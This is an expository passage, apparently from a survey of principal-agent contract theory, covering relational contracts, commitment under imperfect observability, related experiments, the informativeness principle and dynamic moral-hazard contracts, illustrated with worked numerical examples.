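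Suppose each unit of stock lasts for ever and earns the principal 0.1 a year, both parties discount the future at 10 per cent a year, and an effort of u costs the agent u²/2 a year. A unit of stock then has a present value of 1 to her, and she wants an effort of 1. She can induce it by paying him 0.1 a year for every unit above the starting level and charging him a fixed 0.5 a year. At the start, the contract is worth 0 to him, the same as refusing it. If the stock later rises by 5 units, the contract is worth 5 to him, and she would gain by cancelling it and offering the same terms with the current stock as the new starting level. If bad luck lowers the stock by 5 units, the contract is worth −5 to him, and he would gain by leaving.

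Long and Sorger consider a contract that neither party could ever gain by ending. Such a contract would have to be worth exactly 0 to the agent at every level of the stock, so he would gain nothing by increasing the stock and would make no effort.

### Repetition in place of commitment

If the parties expect to work together again, the principal may keep a promise that no court would enforce. Economists call such an agreement a relational contract. It holds because each party values the future of the relationship more than the gain from breaking the agreement.

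Suppose the principal and the agent repeat the checking example indefinitely. The agent works carefully as long as she has always checked and paid, and works quickly for ever after her first breach. Let δ be the discount factor, the value to her now of receiving 1 in the next period. Keeping the promise gives her 7.5 in every period. Breaking it saves her 1.5 now but reduces her payoff from 7.5 to 5 in every later period, a loss worth 2.5δ/(1−δ) today. She therefore keeps the promise if

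1.5 ≤ 2.5δ/(1−δ),

which holds when δ is at least 0.375. The agent's threat is credible, because if he expects no payment, quick work is his best choice, and if she expects quick work, she has no reason to check or pay.

The discount factor also reflects the chance that the relationship will end. A perfectly patient principal would keep the promise even if each job had a 60 per cent chance of being the last, since δ would then be 0.4. But the arrangement fails if both parties know in advance which job is the last. She will not pay for that job, so he will do it quickly whatever has happened before. She then has nothing to lose by breaking her promise on the job before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier job.

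A short punishment can be enough to make the principal keep her promise. If the agent works quickly for one period after a breach and then returns to careful work, the principal keeps her promise when δ is at least 0.6. With two periods of quick work, δ need only be about 0.42. Zheng and colleagues describe a similar choice for a leader with closed-loop information, who can threaten to punish the follower for two or three stages instead of for the rest of the game. Shorter punishments do less damage after a mistake, but they deter only players who give more weight to the next few periods.

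Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, shows that the need for self-enforcement limits how much the principal can promise. In the checking example, suppose the principal draws lots in public after each job, checks one job in ten, and pays 10 if the agent did that job carefully. His expected pay is still 1, and on average she spends only 0.05 on checks and gets 7.95. But when a job is drawn, she can save 10.5 by breaking her promise, so she keeps it only if δ is at least about 0.78. A less patient principal must use the more expensive rule with the smaller payment.

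Levin also finds that the best relational contract can often be the same in every period. When the agent's action is hidden, the contract needs only two levels of pay, a bonus if measured performance is good enough and no bonus otherwise.

The threat of permanent quick work doesn't deter the principal if she expects the agent to forgive her at once. After a breach, she would gain by persuading him to start again, and he would lose nothing by agreeing. In *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, Watson (2021) surveys models that differ in how actively the parties renegotiate. Watson also notes that almost all contracts combine self-enforcement with outside enforcement. For example, a court may enforce an employee's salary while the bonus depends on trust.

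### What the agent has to observe

Relational contracts require memory. In the checking example, every period is the same and the physical state does not record earlier breaches. Under a feedback pattern, the agent therefore could not treat a principal who had cheated him differently from one who had always paid. The threat would be impossible, and the principal would get 5 in every period.

The agent must also see whether the principal checks. If he sees only the payment, she can skip the check and pay him 1 anyway. After careful work he could not tell the difference, so she would save 0.5 without risking the relationship. He would expect this and work quickly, because he would be paid either way.

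If the principal hires a different agent for each job, every new agent has to learn how she treated the earlier ones. The new agent must also know how the earlier ones worked, or at least what the checks found. Under the principal's rule, an agent who worked quickly receives nothing, so a missing payment alone doesn't show that she broke the rule.

The hardest case is when only the principal sees the result of a check that sometimes mistakes careful work for quick work. An agent who worked carefully and received nothing cannot tell whether the check was wrong or she is lying. If he always accepted her word, she would always report quick work and save the payment, so he must respond to some bad reports even though they may be honest. Levin (2000) found, in the working-paper version of his article, that when performance measures are private in this way, a self-enforcing agreement must allow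 for the possibility that the parties separate even though neither has broken it.

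## What if the agent cannot see what the principal has committed to?

A binding promise may gain the principal nothing if the agent does not know what she promised. Suppose she will see how the agent worked. Before he starts, she writes down what she will pay for careful work and for quick work, and seals the paper in an envelope. When he has finished, a court opens it and makes her pay what she wrote. The agent works carefully only if he expects the paper to offer at least 1 for careful work. But if he expects that, she does better to write 0, because he cannot see what she wrote and will work carefully anyway. He anticipates this, so he works quickly and she gets 5, the same as without commitment.

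In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that a commitment is useful only if it is irreversible and the other side reliably learns of it. Bagwell (1995) concluded in *Commitment and observability in games* that even a slight error in what the follower observes removes the advantage of moving first.

### Bagwell's argument

Turocy's (2016) *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, a worked example for the game-theory software Gambit, gives these payoffs for Bagwell's illustration. Each player chooses S (for Stackelberg) or C (for Cournot, in whose model firms choose their outputs simultaneously). The leader's payoff is listed first.

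| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The follower always gains 1 by matching the leader. The leader always gains 1 by playing C instead of S, but she gains 2 if the follower plays S instead of C. If they move simultaneously, she plays C, he matches her, and she gets 4. If she moves first and he sees her action, she plays S, he matches her, and she gets 5.

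Now suppose he sees only a signal, s or c, which is right 99 times in 100. If he is certain that the leader plays S, he concludes by Bayes' rule that a signal of c is a mistake, so he plays S whatever the signal. But then she could play C and get 6, so this is not an equilibrium. If he is certain that she plays C, he likewise dismisses a signal of s and always plays C. Her best reply is also C, so this is the only equilibrium in pure strategies, where neither player randomises, and it gives her 4. The result would be the same if the signal were right 9,999 times in 10,000.

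The same reasoning applies to any game of this kind in which every signal is possible after every action, the follower has a single best reply to each action, the follower knows the leader's payoffs, and the leader does not randomise. The pure-strategy equilibria then have exactly the same outcomes as if the players had moved simultaneously.

### Equilibria in mixed strategies

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected to the last condition. If the leader randomises, the follower is no longer certain what she did, so the signal can change his beliefs about it.

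Suppose she plays S with probability 0.99. The follower may then see the signal c either because she played S and the signal was wrong (0.99 × 0.01) or because she played C and the signal was right (0.01 × 0.99). These are equally likely, so he does equally well with S and with C and is willing to randomise. If he sees s, he is almost certain that she played S, so he plays S too.

Let q be the probability that he plays S after c. The leader's expected payoffs are

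from S: 3 + 2(0.99 + 0.01q),

from C: 4 + 2(0.01 + 0.99q).

She is willing to randomise only if these payoffs are equal, which requires q ≈ 0.49. Either action then gives her about 4.99, so she keeps nearly all the advantage of moving first. As the error shrinks, her payoff approaches 5.

In a third equilibrium, the leader plays S with probability 0.01. The follower always plays C after c, and plays S about 51 per cent of the time after s. The leader gets about 4.01. Bagwell found both mixed equilibria, as Oechssler and Schlag (1997) point out in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, but he based his conclusion on the pure one.

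The favourable equilibrium survives only a limited amount of noise. Playing S lowers the leader's payoff by 1 and a matching response raises it by 2, so she will play S only if doing so raises the probability of that response by at least one half. A signal with accuracy p can change this probability by at most 2p − 1, so p must be at least 0.75. At exactly 0.75 she can still get 4.5, but below that she gets 4.

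Van Damme and Hurkens argued that rational players should select the equilibrium near 5. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended part of the result to games with several leaders and followers. Except when payoffs happen to coincide in special ways, at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the game without noise is close to an equilibrium outcome of the game with small noise.

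Oechssler and Schlag instead asked which equilibrium players would reach by trial and error, and most of their models were less favourable to the leader. In a finite population whose members tend to adopt better strategies and occasionally experiment, play settles on C if the population is large enough, which means more than 100 players with an error of 1 per cent. Only one of the processes they studied always led to the leader's preferred equilibrium. It assumes an infinite population of players who respond optimally to the current state of play, and Oechssler and Schlag thought it somewhat unrealistic that players would have the information to do this.

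### When the follower has something to learn

A follower may be uncertain about the leader's action even if she does not deliberately randomise. Oechssler and Schlag report that Adolph (1996) restored the value of commitment by letting players make mistakes in carrying out their choices. Suppose the leader in the example means to play S but 2 per cent of the time accidentally plays C. When the follower sees the signal c, a slip by the leader is about twice as likely as a false signal, so he believes the signal and plays C. If she meant to play C, he would believe the signal s for the same reason. She therefore aims for S and gets about 4.96, and this is the only equilibrium.

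*The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (Maggi, 1999) instead gives the leader private information. For example, the follower may not know her production costs, which affect her best output. He can then know her strategy without knowing which action she took. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that S is so expensive for the leader that she always plays C, and that otherwise she plays S. After a signal of c, the follower believes with probability 0.84 that she played C. He therefore responds to the signal, which gives a leader without the high cost good reason to play S.

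There is also an equilibrium in which both kinds of leader play C and the follower ignores s. Similarly, Maggi's general result is that, with little noise, every equilibrium outcome is close to the Stackelberg outcome, except possibly over a range where leaders with different private information all choose the same action.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, offer a common explanation. If the follower is free to ignore the signal, the leader can gain by committing only if it is useful to the follower. They argue that real followers are never completely certain about a leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs, so Bagwell's result should rarely matter in practice.

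This argument holds only if the follower's doubts about the leader are large compared with his doubts about the signal. If she slipped 0.5 per cent of the time and the signal was wrong 1 per cent of the time, the probability that she had slipped, given a signal of c, would be only about one third. A follower who expected her to aim for S would again ignore the signal.

A message that sometimes fails to arrive does less damage to commitment than one that may be false. Suppose the follower sees the leader's action exactly with probability p and otherwise sees nothing, and the leader does not know which has happened. This breaks the condition that every signal can follow every action, because he never sees S when she played C. Playing S costs her 1 and gains her 2 whenever he sees it. If p is above one half, she therefore plays S and gets the full 5, since a follower who sees nothing correctly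 expects S. In this game, a principal whose agents read her terms 60 per cent of the time and never misread them thus gets her full commitment payoff. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer analyse another game of this type, in which the leader gets her full Stackelberg payoff once p reaches three quarters.

The follower also doesn't need to see the exact action. In the market with a price of 4,000 minus combined output, suppose the leader can prove only that she will produce at least 2,000 units. A follower who expects exactly 2,000 produces 1,000. The leader can't then cut back, so she earns the full 2 million. *The Limits of Commitment*, by Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, studies leaders who can commit only to a set of actions. If the available sets divide the leader's options into separate intervals, she gets something between her Cournot and Stackelberg payoffs. With other collections, she may get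 less than her lowest Cournot payoff.

### Paying to look

Suppose next that the follower can see the leader's action exactly, but only if he spends a little time or money, such as the time it takes to read a contract. In a pure-strategy equilibrium he already knows what she does, so he does not look. She can then change her action without his noticing, and her advantage disappears. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer credit this result to Várdy (2004), who also found a mixed equilibrium that preserves the whole advantage.

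In the two-action game, suppose looking reduces the follower's payoff by 0.01. The leader plays S with probability 0.99. The follower looks half the time and matches her action, and otherwise plays S. If she plays S, she gets 5. If she plays C, she gets 4 when he looks and 6 when he does not, which also averages 5. Looking gains him 1 when she has played C, which happens 1% of the time, so his expected gain of 0.01 exactly offsets the reduction from looking.

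This solution depends on the leader having only a few actions. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, including Stackelberg's market, a small cost of looking gives the same payoffs as if the follower could not look. In Stackelberg's market, this happens because the leader can choose any output. Her expected profit rises with output to a single peak and then falls, however likely the follower is to look. She therefore has one best output and does not randomise, so the follower can predict it and has no reason to pay to look.

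Morgan and Várdy also find that commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational. They use quantal-response equilibrium, in which players make errors, but less often when those errors would lower their payoffs more. The follower therefore cannot predict the leader's exact output, so observing it may be worth the cost.

### What people do in experiments

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction at Humboldt University in Berlin. Their game had the same structure as the one above, with payoffs between 0.80 and 6.40 German marks. The leader again gained half as much from playing C as from a matching response to S, so the same formulas give the mixed equilibria.

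In each of three sessions, 20 leaders and 20 followers played five rounds. Followers saw the leader's action in one session. In the other two, they saw a signal of it that was wrong 1 per cent of the time in one session and 10 per cent in the other. Leaders in these noisy sessions wrote their choice on a sticker inside an envelope. A numbered chip drawn from an urn of 100 determined whether the experimenters wrote the right or the wrong signal on the outside. After choosing, the follower opened the envelope and saw the leader's actual choice. Nobody met the same opponent twice. Huck and Müller then ran a further session of ten rounds with 22 participants and a 10 per cent error. The table gives the number of leaders who chose S.

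| Error in the signal | First round | Last round | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 77% |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 83% |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 51% |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 71% |

Inexperienced leaders facing a 10 per cent error mostly played C, as Bagwell's argument predicts. With experience, they moved towards S in all the noisy sessions. Leaders whose actions the followers could see did not show this trend, and Huck and Müller suspected that some of them had become bored with the simple task and switched for variety. The published version of the experiment (2000) covers four signal qualities and also concludes that experienced players do not behave as Bagwell's result predicts.

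Huck and Müller read the results as tentative support for the mixed equilibrium near the Stackelberg outcome. The leaders' choices in the last rounds fit this equilibrium, which predicts S with probability 0.99 or 0.9. The followers' choices fit less well. The equilibrium predicts that after a signal of c they play S about 49 per cent of the time when the error is 1 per cent and 37.5 per cent when it is 10 per cent, but over all the noisy sessions they did so only about 14 per cent of the time. After a signal of s they played C in about 8 per cent of cases.

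It seems more likely that most followers trusted the signal, which is also how Huck and Müller explain the leaders' behaviour. A leader facing a follower who always trusted a signal that was wrong 10 per cent of the time earned 4.48 marks on average from S and 3.52 from C. Leaders who discovered this had good reason to play S, whether or not play was near an equilibrium.

The sessions were small and gave leaders only two actions. Huck and Müller expected that with more actions, play might settle between the Cournot and Stackelberg outcomes. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report similar findings for other obstacles to observation. In a 2004 experiment, Morgan and Várdy charged followers a fee to see the leader's action, and the leader's advantage survived low fees but not high ones. In experiments where the follower saw the leader's action only some of the time, the leader's advantage tended to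 grow with the chance of observation.

### Contracts written for a third party

Sometimes the principal wants a rival, as well as the agent, to see the contract. Suppose the owner of one firm in the market example hires a manager to choose its output, and the rival's owner chooses his firm's output at the same time. If she bases the manager's pay only on profit, each firm produces about 1,333 units and earns about 1.78 million.

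Suppose the owner now pays the manager in proportion to the sum of the firm's profit and 1,000 for every unit he sells, and sets his salary so that his total pay is the same negligible amount as before. The bonus makes him want to produce more, whatever the rival produces. If the rival sees the contract, he cuts his output to 1,000, the manager produces 2,000, and the owner earns 2 million, which is the Stackelberg leader's profit, without moving first. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer list Fershtman and Judd (1987) among the economists who have studied this use of delegation.

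The advantage disappears if both owners can show each other their contracts. Each owner then chooses a bonus of 800 per unit, each manager produces 1,600, and each firm earns only 1.28 million. Both owners would be better off if neither could show the other her contract.

Suppose the rival cannot see the contract but expects a bonus of 1,000 per unit, and so produces 1,000 units. The owner would then secretly remove the bonus, her manager would produce 1,500 units, and she would earn 2.25 million. Because the rival can foresee this, he does not believe in the bonus, and both firms return to 1,333 units. The hidden contract fails for the same reason as the sealed envelope. Michael Katz studied this problem in his 1991 paper *Game-Playing Agents: Unobservable Contracts as Precommitments*.

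The rival may still infer something about a contract he can't see. If every manager in the industry insisted on a bonus of 1,000 per unit, the owner could not secretly remove it, because she needs the manager to accept the contract. The rival would then produce 1,000 without having read it.

An unseen contract can also influence a rival who moves before the agent. Suppose a buyer offers the principal a share of a gain of 100, and her agent must accept or reject it. If the agent rejects it, both sides get nothing. Her contract fines the agent if he accepts less than 80. A buyer who expects this contract offers 80 without seeing it, and the agent accepts. The principal has no reason to change the contract secretly, since the agent never has to reject an offer and the fine costs her nothing.

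But in another equilibrium, the buyer expects the agent to accept any offer, so he offers almost nothing. A secret fine would then only make the agent reject the little the principal could get. The principal could demand nearly the whole 100 if the buyer could read the contract, but when he cannot, her share depends on which contract he expects.

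## What if the principal sees only the results of the agent's action?

When the principal sees whether the work succeeded but not how the agent did it, her payments can depend only on success or failure. In the running example, success is worth 10 to the principal, and careful work costs the agent 1 and raises the probability of success from 0.5 to 0.9. If she promises a bonus b for success and nothing for failure, he expects 0.9b − 1 from careful work and 0.5b from quick work. He therefore works carefully only if 0.4b is at least 1, so the bonus must be at least 2.5.

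With a bonus of 2.5, the principal pays 2.25 on average and keeps 6.75. This is more than the 5 she gets from quick work, but less than the 8 she keeps when she sees how the agent worked. The difference of 1.25 is a rent for the agent, who would have accepted expected pay of 1. Paying him for failure as well would not help, since she would have to raise the bonus by the same amount. The calculation assumes commitment, so a court or other enforcer must see the result and make her pay.

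The rent can also change which kind of work the principal wants. If success were worth only 4, careful work would still bring in an extra 1.6 for a cost of 1. But she would choose quick work, because she would get 2 from it without having to pay the agent, and only 0.9 × (4 − 2.5) = 1.35 from careful work. The pair would then forgo a net gain of 0.6. Careful work benefits the pair whenever success is worth more than 2.5, but the principal prefers it only when success is worth more than 5.625.

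### Limits on punishment and aversion to risk

In this example the whole loss comes from the rule that the agent cannot pay the principal. Without that rule, she could pay him 1.25 for success and charge him 1.25 for failure. The gap between the two is still 2.5, so he still works carefully, but his expected pay falls to 1 and she keeps 8. Harris and Raviv (1979) found more generally that a principal gains nothing from monitoring a risk-neutral agent, one who cares only about expected amounts. The example shows that this result depends on the principal being able to make the agent bear losses.

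The principal faces a different loss when the agent dislikes risk. Suppose his utility from a net gain of z is −e^(−z), so that an even chance of winning or losing 1 is as bad for him as a sure loss of about 0.43. He can again pay the principal. The cheapest contract that makes him work carefully now pays him about 1.56 for success and charges him about 0.58 for failure. It costs the principal 1.35 on average and leaves her with 7.65. The extra 0.35 only makes up for the risk the agent bears, so she loses it without leaving him better off than if he had refused. The limit on punishment, by contrast, transferred 1.25 from her to him.

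The cost of risk disappears if a bad result proves that the agent disobeyed. If careful work never failed, the principal could pay 1 for success and threaten a large fine for failure, and an agent who worked carefully would face no risk. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) gives an example in which output equals effort plus a random amount between 0 and 1. Any output below the required effort shows that the agent shirked, and the threat of a harsh enough penalty gives both parties what they would get if the principal could see the agent's effort. Usually, though, every result can follow from every action, so the principal has to weigh incentives against risk.

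### How pay should depend on the result

Holmstrom let the agent choose any level of effort, a, and asked how pay should vary with the monetary result, x. Wherever pay is not at an upper or lower limit, the best contract satisfies

G′(x − s(x)) / U′(s(x)) = λ + μ · fₐ(x, a) / f(x, a).

The agent's pay is s(x), and the principal keeps x − s(x). U′ and G′ measure how much the agent and the principal, respectively, value a little more money. The function f(x, a) gives the probability of result x at effort a (or the probability density, if results vary continuously), and fₐ is the rate at which f changes as effort rises. The number λ is the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint that the principal must give the agent enough utility to accept, and μ is the multiplier on the constraint that a must be the effort he would choose for himself.

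If the principal could see the agent's effort, μ would be zero and the ratio on the left would be the same for every result. This is the condition for sharing risk efficiently, and a risk-neutral principal would pay a flat sum. Holmstrom proved that μ is positive when effort is hidden. The agent therefore receives more after results that extra effort makes more likely, and less after results that it makes less likely.

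A statistician estimating effort from the result would use the same ratio, fₐ/f. The principal doesn't need to estimate effort, because she designed the contract and knows what effort it induces. Holmstrom concedes this but defends the comparison with statistical estimation as close to how people reason in practice. The contract still rewards evidence of effort, because the agent would otherwise not make the effort.

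In his main example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs on average before it fails. The principal earns 1 for each unit of time the machine runs. The repairman's utility from pay s is 2√s, and effort a lowers his utility by a². For one set of values, the best contract pays (¼ + x/2)² after a running time of x. The repairman receives about 0.06 if the machine fails at once, 0.25 if it lasts the average time of 0.5, and 1.56 if it lasts for 2. The principal keeps about 0.19 on average. If she could see his effort and had to leave him equally well off, she would ask for an effort of 0.76 instead of 0.5, pay him a flat 0.44 and keep about 0.32 on average.

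The same condition explains deductibles in insurance. If careful driving makes accidents rarer but does not affect the damage when one happens, fₐ/f is the same for every accident. The insurer then learns nothing from the size of the damage about how carefully the customer drove. A risk-neutral insurer should charge the same deductible after every accident and cover the rest.

### Which signals belong in the contract

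The principal may see something besides the result, such as a supervisor's report. Call this signal y. Holmstrom's informativeness principle is that a contract using y can make both parties better off exactly when y adds information about effort to what x already provides. The signal adds nothing if the joint probability of x and y can be written as

f(x, y, a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a),

where g does not depend on effort and h does not depend on the signal. In that case x is what statisticians call a sufficient statistic for effort, and making pay depend on y would only add risk.

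Suppose the repairman's machine can also break because of a part outside his control. Which part failed is informative, and for any given running time he should receive more if the failed part was outside his control. Similarly, if sharecroppers lose the harvest to a natural disaster, the landowner should hold them responsible only as far as efficient risk sharing requires.

Even a very noisy signal has some value. If the principal starts from the best contract without y and makes pay depend very slightly on y, the extra risk is negligible compared with the improvement in incentives. Holmstrom's result does not give the size of the gain, so the signal may still cost more than it is worth. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb find that the gain from a more precise signal can fall towards zero as the conflict between the parties weakens.

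In the running example, a reviewer might pass 80 per cent of careful jobs and 50 per cent of quick ones, whether or not the job succeeds. If the principal pays only for successes that pass, careful work earns the bonus with probability 0.72 and quick work with probability 0.25. The bonus can then fall to about 2.13, and the principal keeps 7.47 instead of 6.75.

The principle can fail when limits on punishment bind. Suppose the principal sends only failed jobs to a better reviewer, who passes 80 per cent of the careful ones and 20 per cent of the quick ones. The probability that a job fails and then passes review is 0.08 if the agent works carefully and 0.10 if he works quickly. Paying for such jobs would therefore favour quick work, and the principal cannot pay less for other failures because the agent already receives nothing for them. The review is informative but does not help her. It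 would help if the agent disliked risk and she could fine him, because she could then fine him less when a failed job passed review.

Holmstrom's derivation also replaces the requirement that a be the agent's best choice with the weaker requirement that small changes in effort bring him no gain. This shortcut is not valid in general. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* studies the principle without this shortcut, and describes it as widely believed to be the most robust result in this literature. Researchers have used the principle to judge chief executives' pay by looking for informative signals that their contracts ignore.

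Often the principal has to pay for a better signal. *Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, considers a customer who buys code from a generative AI service and cannot see which model wrote it. The customer can test the code almost for free by compiling it, or get better evidence by paying a programmer to read it. The customer commits in advance to a rule for when to inspect and what to pay.

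If the principal can inspect at random, she may have no best contract. In the earlier example with checks costing 0.5, checking one job in ten and paying 10 when a check found careful work left her with 7.95. Checking one in a hundred and paying 100 would leave her with 7.995, and she could always do slightly better with rarer checks and larger payments. Garbuz and colleagues prove that such games need not have a Stackelberg equilibrium. One does exist if the payment after an inspection cannot exceed the payment without one, or if the principal cannot commit to inspection probabilities.

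### Why the contract should remember

If the agent does a second job, the principal could repeat the one-job contract, but she can do better by letting his pay for the second job depend on the result of the first. To see how much better, suppose his utility from pay w is 2√w, careful work lowers his utility by 0.4, and he could get a utility of 1.6 per job elsewhere. Success is still valuable enough for her to want careful work on both jobs.

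For a single job, the cheapest contract pays 1.10 for success and 0.30 for failure. The cheapest contract for two jobs makes these payments:

| Result of first job | Pay for first job | Pay for second job if it succeeds | Pay for second job if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1.05 | 1.16 | 0.33 |
| Failure | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.11 |

The agent receives half of the reward for the first success immediately and the other half as better pay for the second job. Spreading the reward this way exposes him to less risk. The two jobs cost the principal 2.034 on average, compared with 2.045 if she repeated the one-job contract and 2 if she could see how he worked.

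The payments satisfy a condition that Rogerson discovered in 1985, now known as the inverse Euler equation:

1/u′(w₁) = E[1/u′(w₂) | q₁].

Here w₁ and w₂ are the payments for the two jobs, q₁ is the first job's result, u′ is the agent's marginal utility of money, and E[… | q₁] is the average over the second job's possible results, given q₁. An extra unit of money gives the agent u′ units of utility, so giving him one more unit of utility costs the principal 1/u′.

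Georgiadis's proof in *Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems* starts from a contract assumed to be optimal. After a given first result, the principal reduces the agent's utility from the first payment by a small amount and increases his utility from the second payment by the same amount, whatever the second result. The agent's total utility stays the same however he works, so his incentives do not change. If utility were cheaper to provide later, this change would save the principal money, and if it were cheaper to provide now, the opposite change would. The two costs must therefore be equal in an optimal contract.

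The contract must therefore have memory. If pay for the second job did not depend on the first result, the right-hand side would be the same after success and after failure. The first payment would then also be the same, and the agent would have no reason to work carefully on the first job.

The equation also implies that the agent would like to save. After a first success in the example, his marginal utility of money is 0.976, but he expects it to average 1.011 after the second job. The principal wants him to spend the money at once, because an agent with savings has less to fear from a failure. Rogerson's result therefore assumes that he can neither save nor borrow.

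Both parties must also be unable to leave the contract after the first job. If the agent failed at that job, he can expect utility of only 1.15 from the second, after the cost of effort, and he would leave because he could get 1.6 elsewhere. If he succeeded, he can expect 1.65, and the principal would replace him to save money.

### Reducing the history to a promise

After ten jobs that can each succeed or fail, there are 1,024 possible histories. Spear and Srivastava (1987) showed in *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting* that the principal can track the agent's promised value instead of the full history. The promised value is the discounted utility that the agent can expect from the rest of the contract.

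The agent's earlier decisions depended only on how much utility would follow each result, not on how the principal would provide it. If the rest of the contract were not the cheapest way to provide the promised utility, she could replace it with a cheaper one that gives him the same utility, without changing any earlier incentive.

Georgiadis writes the problem for a job that either succeeds or fails. With the probabilities of the running example, the principal's best payoff when she owes the agent U is

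V(U) = max { 0.9[S_H − h(u_H) + δV(U_H)] + 0.1[S_L − h(u_L) + δV(U_L)] },

and her choices must satisfy

0.9(u_H + δU_H) + 0.1(u_L + δU_L) − c = U,

(u_H + δU_H) − (u_L + δU_L) ≥ c/0.4.

The subscripts H and L stand for success and failure. S is the value of the result to the principal, u is the utility she gives the agent immediately, and h(u) is the money needed to provide it. U_H and U_L are the new promises for the future, δ is the discount factor, and c is the agent's cost of careful work. The equality requires that she keep her existing promise. The inequality ensures that careful work is worthwhile for the agent, where 0.4 is how much careful work raises the chance of success. Each new promise becomes the U of the next job, so the same problem repeats.

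In the optimal contract, success raises both the agent's immediate pay and his promised value. The principal must be able to commit to these promises, even when she would gain by replacing the agent or lowering his pay. If she cannot commit, she can use only promises that the parties will find it in their own interest to keep, as in the relational contracts described earlier.

### Why the agent eventually retires

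Sannikov (2008), in *A Continuous-Time Version of the Principal–Agent Problem*, lets work and pay continue without a break. Total output X grows at a rate equal to the agent's effort, A, plus random disturbances. The principal observes X but not A, and pays him at rate C. His promised value, W, then changes according to

dW = ρ(W − u(C) + h(A)) dt + ρY(dX − A dt).

In this equation ρ is the discount rate of both parties, u(C) is the agent's utility from pay, and h(A) is now his cost of effort. The first term describes how what the principal owes the agent changes over time. It grows with interest, like a debt, falls when she pays him, and rises when he bears the cost of effort. In the second term, dX − A dt is the amount by which output exceeds what she expected, and Y measures how strongly his promised value responds to it. If he works as planned, these surprises average zero.

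The principal controls effort through Y, which corresponds to the sensitivity Z in the game that Hernández and colleagues analysed. The agent works until the marginal cost of effort, h′(A), equals Y. To get more effort, the principal must therefore raise Y, which exposes the agent to more risk.

Random disturbances eventually push W to one of two limits, where the agent stops working for good. The lower limit is zero. The principal can't promise less, because the agent can always get at least zero by making no effort. If the agent might still be paid, he could make no effort and expect more than zero. So when W is zero, he receives no further pay, and the principal can't motivate him to work.

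At the upper limit, the agent has become too expensive to motivate. In Sannikov's numerical example, utility from pay is √C, and the agent's first bit of effort lowers his utility at a rate of 0.4 per unit. When his pay is C, compensating him for this takes 0.8√C in money per unit of effort. Once C exceeds about 1.56, that is more than the one unit of output that a unit of effort produces. The principal retires him on constant pay before that point, because she would also have to compensate him for risk.

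This result assumes that the principal commits to the whole contract at the start, that the agent can never leave or save, and that both are equally patient. It also assumes that the agent's utility cannot fall below a fixed level and that extra money matters less to him the more he has. If the agent can take another job, he quits at the lower limit. If the firm can promote him to more productive work, promotion may replace retirement at the upper limit. Better outside offers and better promotion prospects both lead the principal to postpone more of the agent's pay.

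Sannikov also finds that the cost of providing incentives vanishes as the parties become very patient. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, had shown that patient parties can get close to the efficient outcome by reviewing performance over long periods. Over 100 jobs in the running example, careful work produces 90 successes on average, with a standard deviation of 3, while quick work produces only 50. If the principal punishes the agent when he has fewer than 80 successes, she will almost never punish careful work by mistake. He could still do a few jobs quickly with little risk, but a longer review reduces the share of jobs he can do this way. Radner's result concerns equilibrium play, so it relies on the parties' interest in continuing rather than on a permanently binding contract.

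### When a fixed share of output is best

The contracts so far have been complicated, but many real ones pay a salary and a share of output. In 1987, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved that such a linear contract is optimal under certain conditions, which Sannikov summarises. The agent works over a fixed period and receives a single payment at the end. Output follows the same kind of random process as in Sannikov's model. The agent has exponential utility, like the risk-averse agent above, and his effort costs him money, so his wealth doesn't affect how much risk he will bear or how much pay he wants for effort.

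Under these conditions, luck early in the period does not change what the principal wants from the agent later, so she gives him the same incentive at every moment. His rewards then add up to a fixed share of total output. A bonus for reaching a target would work less well, because the agent could relax if he was far ahead or give up if he was hopelessly behind.

This argument requires the agent to adjust his effort as he watches output accumulate. If he had to choose his effort once, at the start, the principal could come close to the efficient outcome with a very harsh penalty for very low output, a result Georgiadis attributes to James Mirrlees. Hiding the accumulated output from the agent would also prevent him from adjusting to it.

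To find the best share, suppose the agent's pay is α + βx, where output x equals his effort a plus a disturbance with variance σ². Effort costs him ca²/2, and r measures his aversion to risk. He chooses a = β/c. Bearing the risk is as bad for him as losing rβ²σ²/2 for certain. The principal can adjust the salary α until he is just willing to accept, so she wants the share that maximises their joint gain,

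β/c − β²/(2c) − rβ²σ²/2.

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β = 1/(1 + rcσ²).

With r = c = 1 and σ² = 1, the agent should receive half of output. His effort is then 0.5, and the principal gains 0.25. If σ² is 3 instead, his share and his effort are both 0.25, and she gains 0.125. If she could see his effort, it would be 1 and she would gain 0.5. If r were zero, β would be 1, so the agent would keep all the output and pay the principal a fixed fee. She would then lose nothing by not seeing his effort.

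The contract assumes that both parties are bound until the final payment and that output captures everything the principal cares about. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes how his work moved from narrow models of performance pay to models in which employees have several tasks and firms also use incentives other than money.

### What changes if the agent can save in secret

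If the agent has savings that the principal cannot see, the promised value is no longer enough, because two agents promised the same utility may respond differently to the same contract if one of them has savings. *A Solvable Continuous Time Dynamic Principal-Agent Model* (Williams, 2015) compares three information structures in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The agent's effort adds to the principal's assets, from which she pays him and draws her own income. Both have exponential utility and are equally risk-averse.

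| Information structure | What the principal sees | Effort | Timing of the agent's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
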